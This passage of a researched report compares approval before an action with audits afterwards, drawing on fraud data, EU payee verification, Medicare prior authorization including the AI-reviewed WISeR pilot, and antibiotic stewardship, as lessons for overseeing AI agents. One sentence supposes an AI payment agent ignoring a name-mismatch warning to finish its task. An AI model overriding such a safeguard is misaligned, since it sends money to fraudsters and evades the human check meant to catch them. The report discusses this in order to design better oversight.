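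The researchers acknowledge that the corrected cases are probably only a fraction of the errors. A model trained on them may learn to find the kinds of mistake that people already notice. If no one has ever spotted a certain type of error, the training data will label every example of it as correct.

Some evidence suggests that ranking exceptions by how suspicious they are helps auditors find errors. Svanberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of duplicate payments in a US county, in which auditors who followed up the most suspicious 15% of exceptions found about 57% to 75% of the errors. They would have found about 15% of the errors by following up a random 15% of exceptions.

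New AI agents will often have too few known errors for this approach. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and they say fraud is usually too rare. In the earlier example, the agent made ten bad plans a week and a 5% audit found an average of 0.4 of them a week, so the auditors would need about 48 years to collect 1,000. The company could plant errors or borrow examples from similar agents, but it would then have to check that these resembled the agent's real errors.

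### Does finding fraud sooner reduce the loss?

The largest set of data on detection delay comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted between seven and 12 months, and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

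Some of this link must be causal, because catching a fraud prevents further losses from it. But longer frauds also tend to involve more senior people. Owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 over 23 months, while ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 over eight months. At the employees' rate of about $6,300 a month, a 23-month fraud would have taken about $145,000, less than a third of the executives' figure. Much of the difference therefore comes from executives stealing faster, and catching an employee's fraud sooner would save less than the overall figures suggest.

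The evidence on monitoring has a similar weakness. Organisations that used proactive data monitoring had a median loss 53% lower than those that didn't, and surprise audits were associated with a 50% reduction, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the ACFE's results by the accounting firm Porte Brown. But a company that monitors its data probably has other good controls. The data also include only frauds that somebody discovered.

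Tips were still the most common source of detection. ACFE found that they exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of them came from employees. An organisation that replaces staff with AI agents may lose some of these tips, because fewer employees will be there to notice that something is wrong. Customers and suppliers, who together provided about a third of the tips, can still report problems that affect them.

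Frequent checks can be valuable even when each one is weak. Suppose a fraud costs $9,400 a month, the ACFE's typical figure, and a thorough annual audit has an 80% chance of finding it each time. If the fraud begins at a random point in the year, it will last nine months on average and cost about $85,000. A daily automatic check with only a 1% chance of finding the fraud each time will take 100 days on average, limiting the loss to about $31,000.

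But the daily check has this advantage only if each day brings a new chance of detection. A rule that flags invoices from unapproved suppliers will miss the fraud every day if the thief uses an approved one. The annual auditor can ask different questions each year, so may be the only one who finds the fraud.

### Payments that become final within seconds

A daily audit is fast enough for a fraud that lasts months, but far too slow for a single transfer that the recipient can withdraw within minutes. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation (2024) has made instant transfers much more widely available by requiring banks that offer ordinary transfers in euros to offer instant ones too, which arrive within ten seconds at any time of day. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant transfers by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025.

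After the money has arrived, the payer's bank can ask for it back, but recovery generally depends on the recipient's cooperation. An honest customer who receives a refund twice may agree, but a fraudster won't, and may already have moved the money through several other accounts. Insurers, however, can often recover wrongly paid medical claims by deducting them from later payments to the same hospital.

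The regulation therefore added a check before execution. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer *verification of payee* free of charge, for ordinary transfers as well as instant ones. It works as follows:

1. The payer enters the recipient's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether they belong together.
3. If the name doesn't match, the bank warns the payer that the money may go to the wrong person. If it almost matches, the bank shows the name on the account.
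4. The payer decides whether to authorise the transfer.

A bank that fails to carry out the check must refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027 to introduce the service.

Suppose a fraudster writes to the kettle shop, pretending to be its supplier, and asks it to use a new account number. If the account is in another name, the check will produce a warning before the shop pays. But the check only compares a name with an account. The details will still match if the fraudster sets up a company and uses its real name to invoice the shop for kettles that don't exist, or if the shop refunds the right customer twice.

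The check leaves the decision to the payer, so an AI agent making the payment might ignore the warning in order to finish its task. The shop can prevent this by having its payment software hold any transfer with a mismatch until a person has reviewed it. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, so a shop that sends its refunds this way should make sure the check is switched on.

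Customers can also set a limit on instant payments, either per transfer or per day. A shop that never needs to send more than €2,000 a day instantly can set that as its limit, which caps its daily loss from instant payments at that amount even if the agent ignores every warning.

The regulation moved the sanctions check out of the payment process. Banks used to compare the names on individual transfers with sanctions lists, and a false match could hold up a payment while staff investigated, which would take longer than the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment. For instant payments, banks now check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day and immediately after the EU adds a name, and they are not allowed to repeat the check during the transfer. A bank can do this in advance because it already knows who its customers are, but it can only check the account number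 for mistakes after the shop has typed it.

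## Health insurance: prior authorization and review after treatment

Health insurers can check two separate actions, the treatment and the payment for it. A hospital can repay an insurer for an unnecessary operation, but a patient who waits weeks for permission to have one can't get that time back. Much of the best evidence comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people.

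### Before treatment, before payment or after both

In *prior authorization*, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. She sends the patient's details, the proposed treatment and the medical records that show why the patient needs it. Reviewers check the request against the insurer's coverage rules and tell her whether the insurer will pay.

Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, has rarely required prior authorization. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the usual process. The doctor treats the patient and then sends a claim to a private contractor, which pays it on Medicare's behalf. For a small percentage of claims, the contractor reads the medical records before paying. This *pre-payment review*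 audits treatment that has already been given, but it also serves as an approval step for the payment.

An insurer can also pay first and look for mistakes later, an approach called "pay and chase". In *retrospective utilization review*, its auditors read the records of past treatment and reclaim money for unnecessary care. If the insurer suspects fraud, it can refer the case to prosecutors instead.

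| Check | Has the patient had the treatment? | Has the insurer paid? | Immediate effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | No | No | The patient waits, pays or goes without |
| Pre-payment review | Yes | No | The doctor or hospital goes unpaid |
| Retrospective review | Yes | Yes | The doctor or hospital repays the insurer |

A wrong refusal before treatment therefore mainly harms the patient, while one after treatment mainly harms an organisation that can appeal and get its money back.

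### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Dialysis patients have their blood cleaned at a clinic, usually three times a week. Medicare is supposed to pay for an ambulance only if a patient is too ill to travel safely any other way, but many passengers could have gone by car or public transport. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million scheduled ambulance rides to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025). That is about $205 a ride, so a patient who took an ambulance both ways to every session would cost Medicare about $64,000 a year.

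The monthly number of rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of dialysis patients grew by only 54%, according to an account of the research by the University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business. Prosecutors brought criminal and civil cases against ambulance companies, but were much more active in some federal court districts than in others. In 2014, Medicare also began to require prior authorization in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. It extended the requirement to five more states and the District of Columbia in 2016 and to the rest of the country in 2022. The researchers could therefore compare places where each kind of enforcement had started with places where it hadn't.

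Prior authorization cut the number of rides by 68% almost immediately. Criminal cases cut rides by 24% and billing by 19%, while civil cases had no measurable effect.

Patients seem to have come to no harm. In more than 15 million monthly patient records, the researchers found no significant change in the number of dialysis sessions and no apparent effect on hospital admissions or deaths. The same was true of the patients who had relied on ambulances most. But almost a quarter of the ambulance companies left the market within a month.

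*Ambulance Taxis*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains the weakness of lawsuits. The researchers suspected more than a thousand companies of overbilling, but only a few dozen were prosecuted. Those that lost often paid less than half of what they owed, because a small company can dissolve without paying, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Suppose courts order 40 companies in 1,000 to repay what they took, and each pays half. A company that takes $1 million can then expect to repay only $20,000 on average. Prior authorization avoids the judgment-proof problem because the company never receives the money. Criminal cases did have some effect, perhaps because an owner can't escape prison by dissolving the company.

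The researchers calculate that nationwide prior authorization starting in 2003 would have saved $4.8 billion and cost the government less than $30 million a year. Even over 15 years, the savings would be more than $10 for each dollar spent on reviews. The reviews cost so little partly because the paperwork concerned the patient's condition, so one review can cover many rides for someone on dialysis.

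The study compares approval with litigation, not with a sampled audit. Auditors can examine many more companies than prosecutors can, and they don't have to prove a crime. But an ordinary audit might have failed here too. Suppose an unnecessary ride brings in $205 and costs the company $100 to provide. If an audit only makes the company repay the $205, the ride is profitable unless the chance of losing the payment is at least 51%. Medicare would have needed to audit more than half of all rides, or to add a penalty that the companies couldn't avoid.

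### Audits of hospital stays

Medicare's audits of hospitals are a better test of checking afterwards. Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found that the audits saved the government $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on them.

In 2011, Medicare began to let four private audit firms reclaim payments for hospital stays that patients hadn't needed. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of all admissions. They didn't choose at random. A typical audit went as follows:

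1. The firm's software searched Medicare's claims for signs of an error.
2. A nurse or medical coder asked the hospital for the patient's records and read them.
3. The firm wrote to the hospital with its decision and, if Medicare had overpaid, demanded the money back.
4. The hospital could appeal.

In 2011, these reviews found an overpayment in 37% of cases, an underpayment in 6% and no error in the other 57%. Overpaid hospitals had to return the money but faced no further penalty. The firms kept between 9% and 12.5% of the payments they corrected.

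Each audit firm covered its own region, and some audited much more than others. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of the borders between regions, before and after 2011. A firm might have focused on hospitals whose admissions were already changing, so she used the audit rate at other hospitals in the same state to isolate the effect of the firm's general strictness.

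Auditing one more admission in every 100 led hospitals to admit about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Most of the reduction was in stays of two days or less. The table shows what that extra auditing was worth at an average hospital by 2015.

| Effect of raising the 2011 audit rate by one percentage point | Amount per hospital |
|---|---|
| Fees Medicare paid to the audit firm | $88,000 |
| Money Medicare reclaimed and kept | $232,000 |
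| Medicare's total savings, including admissions avoided | $2.08 million |
| Hospital's cost of complying | $455,000 |

The reclaimed money alone would have covered the cost of the audits, but 89% of the savings came from deterrence, as hospitals stopped making some admissions. These figures assume that Medicare returned 68% of the reclaimed money in a settlement it offered to hospitals that dropped their appeals. If Medicare had kept all the money, the return would have been $29 per dollar, and deterrence would have accounted for 72% of the savings.

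Reclaiming a payment after an audit returns the money, but the patient has already spent a needless night in hospital. Audits can still reduce this kind of harm by deterring needless stays.

Counting hospitals' compliance costs as well as Medicare's own spending reduces the savings from $24 to just under $4 for each dollar spent. Hospitals incurred most of their compliance costs in a single burst in 2011, and those that faced more audits were more likely to install software that checks whether a patient meets the insurer's rules for admission. Admissions stayed lower even after Medicare scaled the audits back in 2014. An audit programme may therefore need to be strict only at first, if those it audits make lasting improvements in response.

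To test whether the audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected hospital stays from these audits if they lasted past two midnights. Patients who arrived at an emergency department just after midnight were less likely to reach a second midnight than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a higher risk of audit. Florida hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Among patients of moderate severity, the chance of admission fell by as much as 25%, yet they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits are a rough measure of health and would miss patients who recovered more slowly at home.

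### Why approval and audit both worked

The two studies covered different kinds of provider. When an auditor asks for money, a small ambulance company can disappear more easily than a hospital, which has buildings, a reputation and a steady income from Medicare.

They also dealt with different kinds of error. Many ambulance companies billed for rides that they had good reason to know were unnecessary, and the rides stopped almost as soon as Medicare stopped paying for them. Hospital admissions fell over about two years, which Shi takes as a sign that hospitals had made some of the unnecessary admissions unknowingly and needed time to improve how they decided whom to admit. An audit can teach an organisation about its honest mistakes, but not about claims it already knew were false.

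Prior approval would also have been hard to apply to most Medicare hospital admissions, because 73% of them begin in the emergency department. A patient with chest pain can't wait three days for an answer. Ambulance trips to dialysis, by contrast, are planned and repeated, so the ambulance company can request approval in advance.

Prior authorization saved perhaps $10 per dollar and removed two-thirds of the spending on ambulance rides, while the audits saved at least $24 per dollar but reduced admissions by a few per cent. A government that wants to stop a particular abuse may reasonably choose the check with the lower return. Neither study tested both methods in the same setting, so nobody knows how many ambulance rides a tough audit programme would have prevented.

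In both cases, patients avoided harm because they had an alternative. Dialysis patients who lost their ambulance could usually travel another way, and hospitals kept the emergency patients they didn't admit under observation instead of sending them home. A refusal or a long wait could do much more damage to a patient who has no alternative.

### Harm from waiting

The earlier break-even formula uses a fixed cost of delay, *w*, of $10 per plan, but the harm to a patient from delay depends on how long she waits and what happens to her in the meantime.

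Suppose doctors request a $2,000 procedure for 1,000 patients, and 100 of them don't need it. Reviewers catch 80 of the 100, which saves $160,000. If approval delays the other 900 patients by three weeks, the saving is about $59 per patient per week of delay. Prior authorization then does more harm than good if the harm to a patient from waiting a week, including pain, lost work and worsening health, is worth more than $59. If the wait is only three days, that threshold rises to $415 a week. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay and any injuries the unnecessary procedures might have caused. An insurer that counts only its own costs will require too much prior authorization, because it keeps the $160,000 while patients bear the harm of waiting.

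The harm is also difficult to measure from the insurer's records. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, doctors appeal ten of the refusals, and eight appeals succeed. Doctors probably contest the refusals they are most likely to overturn, so the 80% success rate doesn't show how many of the other 90 refusals were mistakes. Some of those 90 patients won't have needed the treatment, and others will have needed it but given up. Patients whose doctors never ask, because the paperwork is too much trouble, won't appear among the refusals. To find them, an auditor has to start from the medical records of people with the condition, not from the list of requests.

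Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* says that prior authorization can reduce wasteful care but can also deny or delay critical care. Review after treatment can leave patients with a large bill if the insurer declines to pay for care they have already had. Some private Medicare plans reply to critics of automated review that AI helps with clinical decisions and cuts paperwork. Major private insurers have nevertheless promised to use prior authorization less. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the government celebrated their pledge in June 2025, within days of announcing that it would introduce more prior authorization into traditional Medicare.

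### Medicare's experiment with AI reviewers

The new programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run for six years unless Congress stops it. It covers treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, a technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI.

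The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives doctors two options, one of which is to request approval before treatment. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. If the company refuses, the doctor can send more evidence any number of times and can ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

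Alternatively, she can treat the patient immediately and send in the claim. Medicare's contractor then holds the payment while the technology company asks for the records, which the doctor or hospital has 45 days to supply. The company decides within three days of receiving them. The patient doesn't have to wait, but the doctor or hospital may have to absorb the cost of the treatment. A doctor might take that risk on a cheap injection she is confident about, but a hospital probably won't take it on an expensive implant.

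CMS requires a clinician to review a request before an insurer refuses it, but has no equivalent rule for approvals. If AI software proposes the refusal, the clinician checks the AI's decision before it takes effect. This review protects patients only if the clinician examines the records carefully enough to notice when a refusal is wrong, and approval fatigue could lead clinicians to sign off without doing so.

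The companies also have a financial interest in refusing treatment. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays them 25% of what Medicare typically spends on that treatment, after adjustments for quality and for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. A company could earn up to about $500 for refusing a $2,000 procedure, and nothing for approving it. It loses the fee if the doctor wins an appeal, or sends more evidence within 120 days and gets approval, but keeps it if nobody contests a wrong refusal.

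The firms that audited hospital stays also earned a share of the money they saved. Their mistakes were easier to correct than mistakes in prior authorization, because a hospital that won its appeal got its money back. A patient who wins an appeal over prior authorization can start treatment, but the appeal doesn't undo the delay.

### WISeR's first months

The three-day limit proved hard to meet. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some of them for 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and the Ohio company's website for requests was still not working more than a month after it was due to open. CMS told the Washington company that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether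 it was following the rules.

Two of the companies replied in writing. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February.

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when patients don't get these procedures, so they aren't neutral, but the wait they reported is many times the limit CMS set.

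*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) goes further and says the programme has led to widespread delays and denials, and to reports of harm to patients. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued the government to obtain about 1,000 pages of records. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal health officials instead said that prior authorization can help to reduce fraud and contain costs.

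The first measured results came in October. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026. Patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three.

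Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that other treatments showed no significant change, which suggests that WISeR caused the fall. He also points out that the records include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on the patients the programme covers may be larger. If those patients had half of the injections, for example, and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among them.

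But some of the early fall may have been postponed treatment. If the companies had approved every request but made each patient wait three weeks longer, patients would have had 23% fewer treatments in the first quarter, because no one would have been treated in the first three of its 13 weeks. The number would have returned to normal in the second quarter. Use in the pilot states was still below expectations that quarter, so a constant delay can't explain the whole shortfall, but it could be part of the reason the gap narrowed.

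Neprash says the key question is whether the care that patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. The ambulance researchers used records of hospital admissions and deaths to answer this, but nobody has yet done the same for WISeR. The results also don't show what AI contributed, because the pilot states got prior authorization, AI reviewers and a new way of paying those reviewers at the same time. Medicare's ambulance programme had produced a much larger fall without WISeR's AI reviewers.

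Congress may end the Medicare prior authorization pilot before its results are known. The Senate voted along party lines in July to keep it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But a House committee had approved a bill in June that would cut off the pilot's funding, and the temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December.

### Exemptions for doctors with good records

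WISeR moves doctors from approval to audit under a rule that its users call a "gold card". In Texas and the other five states, a doctor qualifies by making at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and having at least 90% of them approved. The review company can lower the threshold but not raise it. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the company can ask for the records of no more than ten claims a year to check that the doctor still follows the rules. Medicare takes back the money for any claim that fails this check.

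The company in Washington State set its threshold at 80% for 2026 and will raise it to 90% in January 2027, according to Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* (2026). By late September, it had listed more than 60 exempt doctors. The company is lenient even though a review company earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests.

Ten claims is a very small sample. The table assumes that the company picks them at random, that its reviewers make no mistakes, and that a doctor keeps the exemption if at least nine of the ten are good.

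| Share of the doctor's claims that meet the rules | Chance of keeping the exemption |
|---|---|
| 95% | 91% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 60% | 5% |

The sample will usually identify a doctor whose standards have fallen sharply. But about one in four doctors who exactly meet the 90% standard will lose their exemption, and more than a third of those at 80% will keep it. A company that gives an AI agent more freedom after ten good plans would be relying on equally weak evidence. It could check many more, since an agent can produce as many plans in an hour as a doctor makes requests in a year.

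Approval rates also partly measure persistence. Virtix Health counts only the final result of each request, so a doctor whose first attempt fails for lack of documents still gets full credit if the second succeeds. This is fair to a doctor who forgot to attach a scan, but a clinic whose staff are good at resubmitting forms can earn an exemption more easily than one that gives up after the first refusal.

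The exemption also changes the doctor's incentives, because she no longer has to justify each treatment in advance. An audit of ten claims may not reveal a gradual increase in unnecessary injections. But Medicare's contractors send the review company all of an exempt doctor's relevant claims every month, so the company's software can detect a sudden doubling in her injections without requesting any records from her.

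## Hospital antibiotics: approval before the first dose or review days later

The Medicare studies tested approval and audit on different kinds of treatment. Antibiotics allow a closer comparison because hospitals have tried both methods on the same prescriptions. The check is medical, unlike an insurer's authorization, which determines who pays.

*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 30% to 50% of antibiotic use is inappropriate. Antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria and can lead to infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. But a doctor treating a feverish patient has good reason to choose a *broad-spectrum* antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, because she doesn't yet know which kind is responsible. Her patient gets the benefit, while much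 of the harm from resistance falls on other patients later. Hospitals therefore run *antimicrobial stewardship* programmes, in which pharmacists and infectious-disease doctors check what their colleagues prescribe.

### How the two checks work

Under *preauthorization*, a doctor who wants to use a restricted antibiotic must get permission from the stewardship team before the first dose. Under *post-prescription review*, also known as prospective audit and feedback, she prescribes what she thinks best, and the team reviews the treatment two or three days later. If the team disagrees, it advises her to stop the drug, change the dose or switch to a narrower-spectrum antibiotic, but she doesn't have to follow the advice.

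This review happens while treatment continues. The stewardship team audits the doses already given, and the doctor can still change the rest of the plan in response. A review after the patient's care has ended comes too late for that.

Waiting also gives the team more information. When a doctor suspects an infection, they send a sample, such as blood or urine, to a laboratory, which tries to grow any bacteria in it and tests which drugs kill them. The results of these *cultures* are typically available by day 3, along with signs of whether the patient is improving, according to *Impact of requiring re-authorization of restricted antibiotics on day 3 of therapy*. Someone who approves the first dose usually has to decide without either.

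*Implementing an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Barlam, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2016), a guideline from two American medical societies, recommends requiring approval before the first dose, reviewing prescriptions days later, or combining the two. It describes a hospital whose spending on injected antibiotics fell by 32% after it began to require approval for selected antibiotics. In intensive care, the share of *Pseudomonas* bacteria that the drug imipenem could still kill rose from 65% to 83%, and patients' survival didn't change significantly. Other hospitals reduced both antibiotic use and resistance with later review.

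### Four teams at Johns Hopkins

In 2013 and 2014, Pranita Tamma and colleagues at Johns Hopkins ran a crossover trial, published in 2017. Two teams of doctors needed approval before prescribing antibiotics, while two others had their prescriptions reviewed later. After four months, the teams swapped methods and continued for another four months. At least two clinicians trained in infectious diseases judged whether each treatment followed the hospital's guidelines.

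| | Approval first | Review later |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment outside guidelines on day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Treatment outside guidelines on day 3 | 41% | 36% |
| Median days of therapy | 8 | 6 |

*Days of therapy* count each drug separately, so a patient who takes two antibiotics for three days has six.

Approval led to much better treatment on day 1, but the advantage was gone by day 3. Some treatments that were reasonable at the start had probably become unreasonable once the culture results came in, and nobody was checking them again.

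Which method does less harm depends on how much worse early errors are than later ones. Suppose treatment lasts seven days under approval and five under review. If the day 1 error rates apply to the first two days and the day 3 rates to the rest, the average patient spends 2.7 days on treatment outside the guidelines under approval and 2.2 under review. Approval is then better only if a day of such treatment does more than about twice as much harm in the first two days as it does later. An early day on too weak a drug could easily be that much worse if a severe infection is spreading, but an early day on an unnecessarily broad drug probably isn't.

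The crossover makes it more likely that review caused the fall in antibiotic use. The teams that began with approval used about the same amount each month, then cut back when they moved to review. The teams that began with review cut back immediately, and their use stayed level when they moved to approval. They may have kept habits they learned from the reviewers, in which case the trial understates the advantage of review. But the trial involved only four teams in one hospital, and the researchers didn't assign them at random.

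Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016) quotes Tamma and colleagues as favouring a combination of prior approval and later review, but prioritising later review where a hospital can't afford both.

### Community hospitals that refused strict approval

Anderson and colleagues planned a similar comparison in four community hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals rejected strict approval because they had no infectious-disease specialist always available and their leaders believed doctors wouldn't accept it. The researchers had to let patients receive the first dose before a pharmacist decided whether the drug could continue. The study therefore compares an early check with a later one, and neither could prevent the first dose.

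Each hospital used one method for six months and then the other. Pharmacists checked 2,692 patients' prescriptions for three kinds of broad-spectrum antibiotic, either soon after the first dose or about 72 hours into treatment.

| | Early check | Review at about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture results available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Treatment judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist advised narrowing or stopping treatment | 13.0% | 29.1% |
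| Pharmacist advised a different dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed the advice in full | 64.1% | 53.5% |

The pharmacists judged twice as many treatments inappropriate at the later review. Some of these may have been appropriate at the early check, because a broad-spectrum drug can be the right choice on day 1 and the wrong one on day 3, when cultures show that a narrower drug would work. The increase therefore doesn't show that the early check missed half of the bad prescriptions. The pharmacists also made these judgements without anyone else checking them.

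Pharmacists recommended a change for 29.0% of patients at the early check and 38.8% at the later one, but doctors followed less of the later advice, so the two methods led to similar numbers of changes. If doctors followed the recommendations at the rates in the table, they changed treatment exactly as advised for about 19 patients in every 100 after the early check and 21 after the later one. The kind of change differed more, since early advice was often about the dose, which leaves the patient on the same drug, while later advice was more often to narrow or stop treatment.

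This may explain why total antibiotic use was about 4% lower during later review than in the same months of the previous year, but no lower during the early check. The researchers caution that the study was too small to measure effects on use reliably. The pharmacists, who had other work, reached only 31% of eligible patients, so in practice both methods checked only a sample.

### What waiting is worth

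A reviewer who waits can find more unnecessary treatment, but patients will already have received some of it. Suppose 100 patients are each due a seven-day course. An approver on day 1 can tell that 20 of them don't need it, and a reviewer at the end of day 3 can tell that 41 don't, roughly the shares Anderson and colleagues found.

If the approver's decision is binding, she prevents 140 days of unnecessary treatment (20 × 7). The reviewer would prevent 164 (41 × 4) if doctors followed all of his advice, and he does better than the approver only if they follow more than 85% of it. If they follow 53.5%, he prevents 88 days, and using both checks prevents about 185, because the reviewer can also find the 21 patients whose treatment looked necessary on day 1.

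The example simplifies by treating every inappropriate prescription as unnecessary, when some patients need a different drug or dose. It also leaves out the risk that approval delays urgent treatment. But it shows that the information gained by waiting to review a prescription has little value unless somebody acts on it.

How often doctors accept the result of a review varies widely between hospitals. Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024) found in *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback* that doctors at a Canadian hospital fully accepted the result of 82% of reviews, and were more likely to do so when the reviewer was a physician.

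Doctors can be hard to persuade to stop a treatment once it has begun. Barlam and colleagues note that doctors may not want to change a treatment if the patient is doing well, even though the patient might be doing just as well without it. In an earlier study of several hospitals, doctors were much more willing to change a drug than to stop it. One of the researchers suggested in Relias Media's *Post-script review, feedback curtails antibiotic use* that the doctors feared an undiscovered infection. Doctors in North Carolina may therefore have accepted later advice less often because of what the pharmacists asked for as well as when they asked.

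### A hospital that moved from approval to review

The results were less encouraging at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. In June 2009, it stopped requiring approval for three common broad-spectrum antibiotics. Instead, every weekday, its stewardship team reviewed the patients taking them. In *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014) used records from 55,336 patients to compare the two years before the change with the two years after.

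When prescriptions needed approval, use of broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria such as *E. coli* had been falling each month by 4 days of therapy per 1,000 days patients spent in hospital. After the change, it rose by 0.8 a month, according to *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* (Jenkins, 2015), a commentary on the study. Patients also stayed in hospital longer.

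Total antibiotic use had been falling by 9.75 a month before the change, and Mehta and colleagues report an increase of 9.65 a month after it. If 9.65 is the change in the trend, as the equivalent figure for gram-negative drugs is, total use stopped falling and stayed roughly level, which would still be a setback but a much smaller one than a steep rise.

The hospital's use of other broad-spectrum antibiotics that still required approval didn't change significantly, which suggests that dropping approval for the three drugs caused the change in their use. But use of antifungal drugs rose even though they still required approval, so Jenkins suspects that something else may also have affected prescribing.

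### Why the studies disagree

The three studies compared review with different alternatives. The North Carolina hospitals had used neither method before, so their fall in antibiotic use suggests that review is better than doing nothing. The Pennsylvania hospital switched to review from approval, which had seemed to be working, and the improvement didn't continue. Perhaps no method could have sustained it for long, because the easiest gains come first. The Johns Hopkins trial was small, but it is the best guide to choosing between the two methods because it compared them over the same months.

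The advantage of approval may also fade. Barlam and colleagues cite a review of 52 studies, which found that restrictive measures such as approval improved prescribing more than persuasive measures after one month, but not after 12 or 24 months. The persuasive measures included education and reminders as well as reviews of prescriptions.

How thoroughly a hospital reviews prescriptions also matters. Barlam and colleagues describe a study of five hospitals in which adding later review reduced antibiotic use at the two with established programmes and dedicated staff, but had no measurable effect at the other three.

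A hospital in Seoul got better results from its reviews by repeating advice that doctors had ignored. It had stopped requiring approval for carbapenems, a powerful group of antibiotics, during a doctors' strike in 2024, and their use rose. *Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) covers patients whose doctors had ignored the reviewers' first advice. With ordinary review, doctors stopped or changed the drug within a week for six of 24 such patients. After the reviewers began to visit the wards and repeat their advice, doctors did so for 31 of 53. Carbapenem use then fell, though the results cover only three months.

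A randomized trial at ten American hospitals suggests that even a well-organized review can have little effect on how many patients are prescribed antibiotics. Reviewers checked the prescriptions of patients who were about to go home. The share who left with antibiotics hardly changed, from 21.9% to 21.8%, according to CIDRAP's *Stewardship intervention fails to reduce antibiotic overuse at discharge, trial finds*. But among patients with certain common infections, the share who got the best drug for the right length of time rose from 46.2% to 58.5%. Six of the hospitals sent advice mainly by electronic message, which doctors may find easier to ignore than a conversation.

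Removing approval doesn't always increase use either. Hospitals in Calgary stopped requiring it in 2022. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in use over the following months, after allowing for trends elsewhere. When pharmacists reviewed 133 patients on the restricted drugs, they wanted to change the treatment of only 13. Infectious-disease teams were already following many of the others, so an approver would have had little to correct.

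### How doctors avoid the check

In North Carolina, 25 of the 80 doctors who answered a survey question said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. They included 14 of 37 doctors during later review and 11 of 43 during approval before the first dose, but the numbers are too small to show a real difference.

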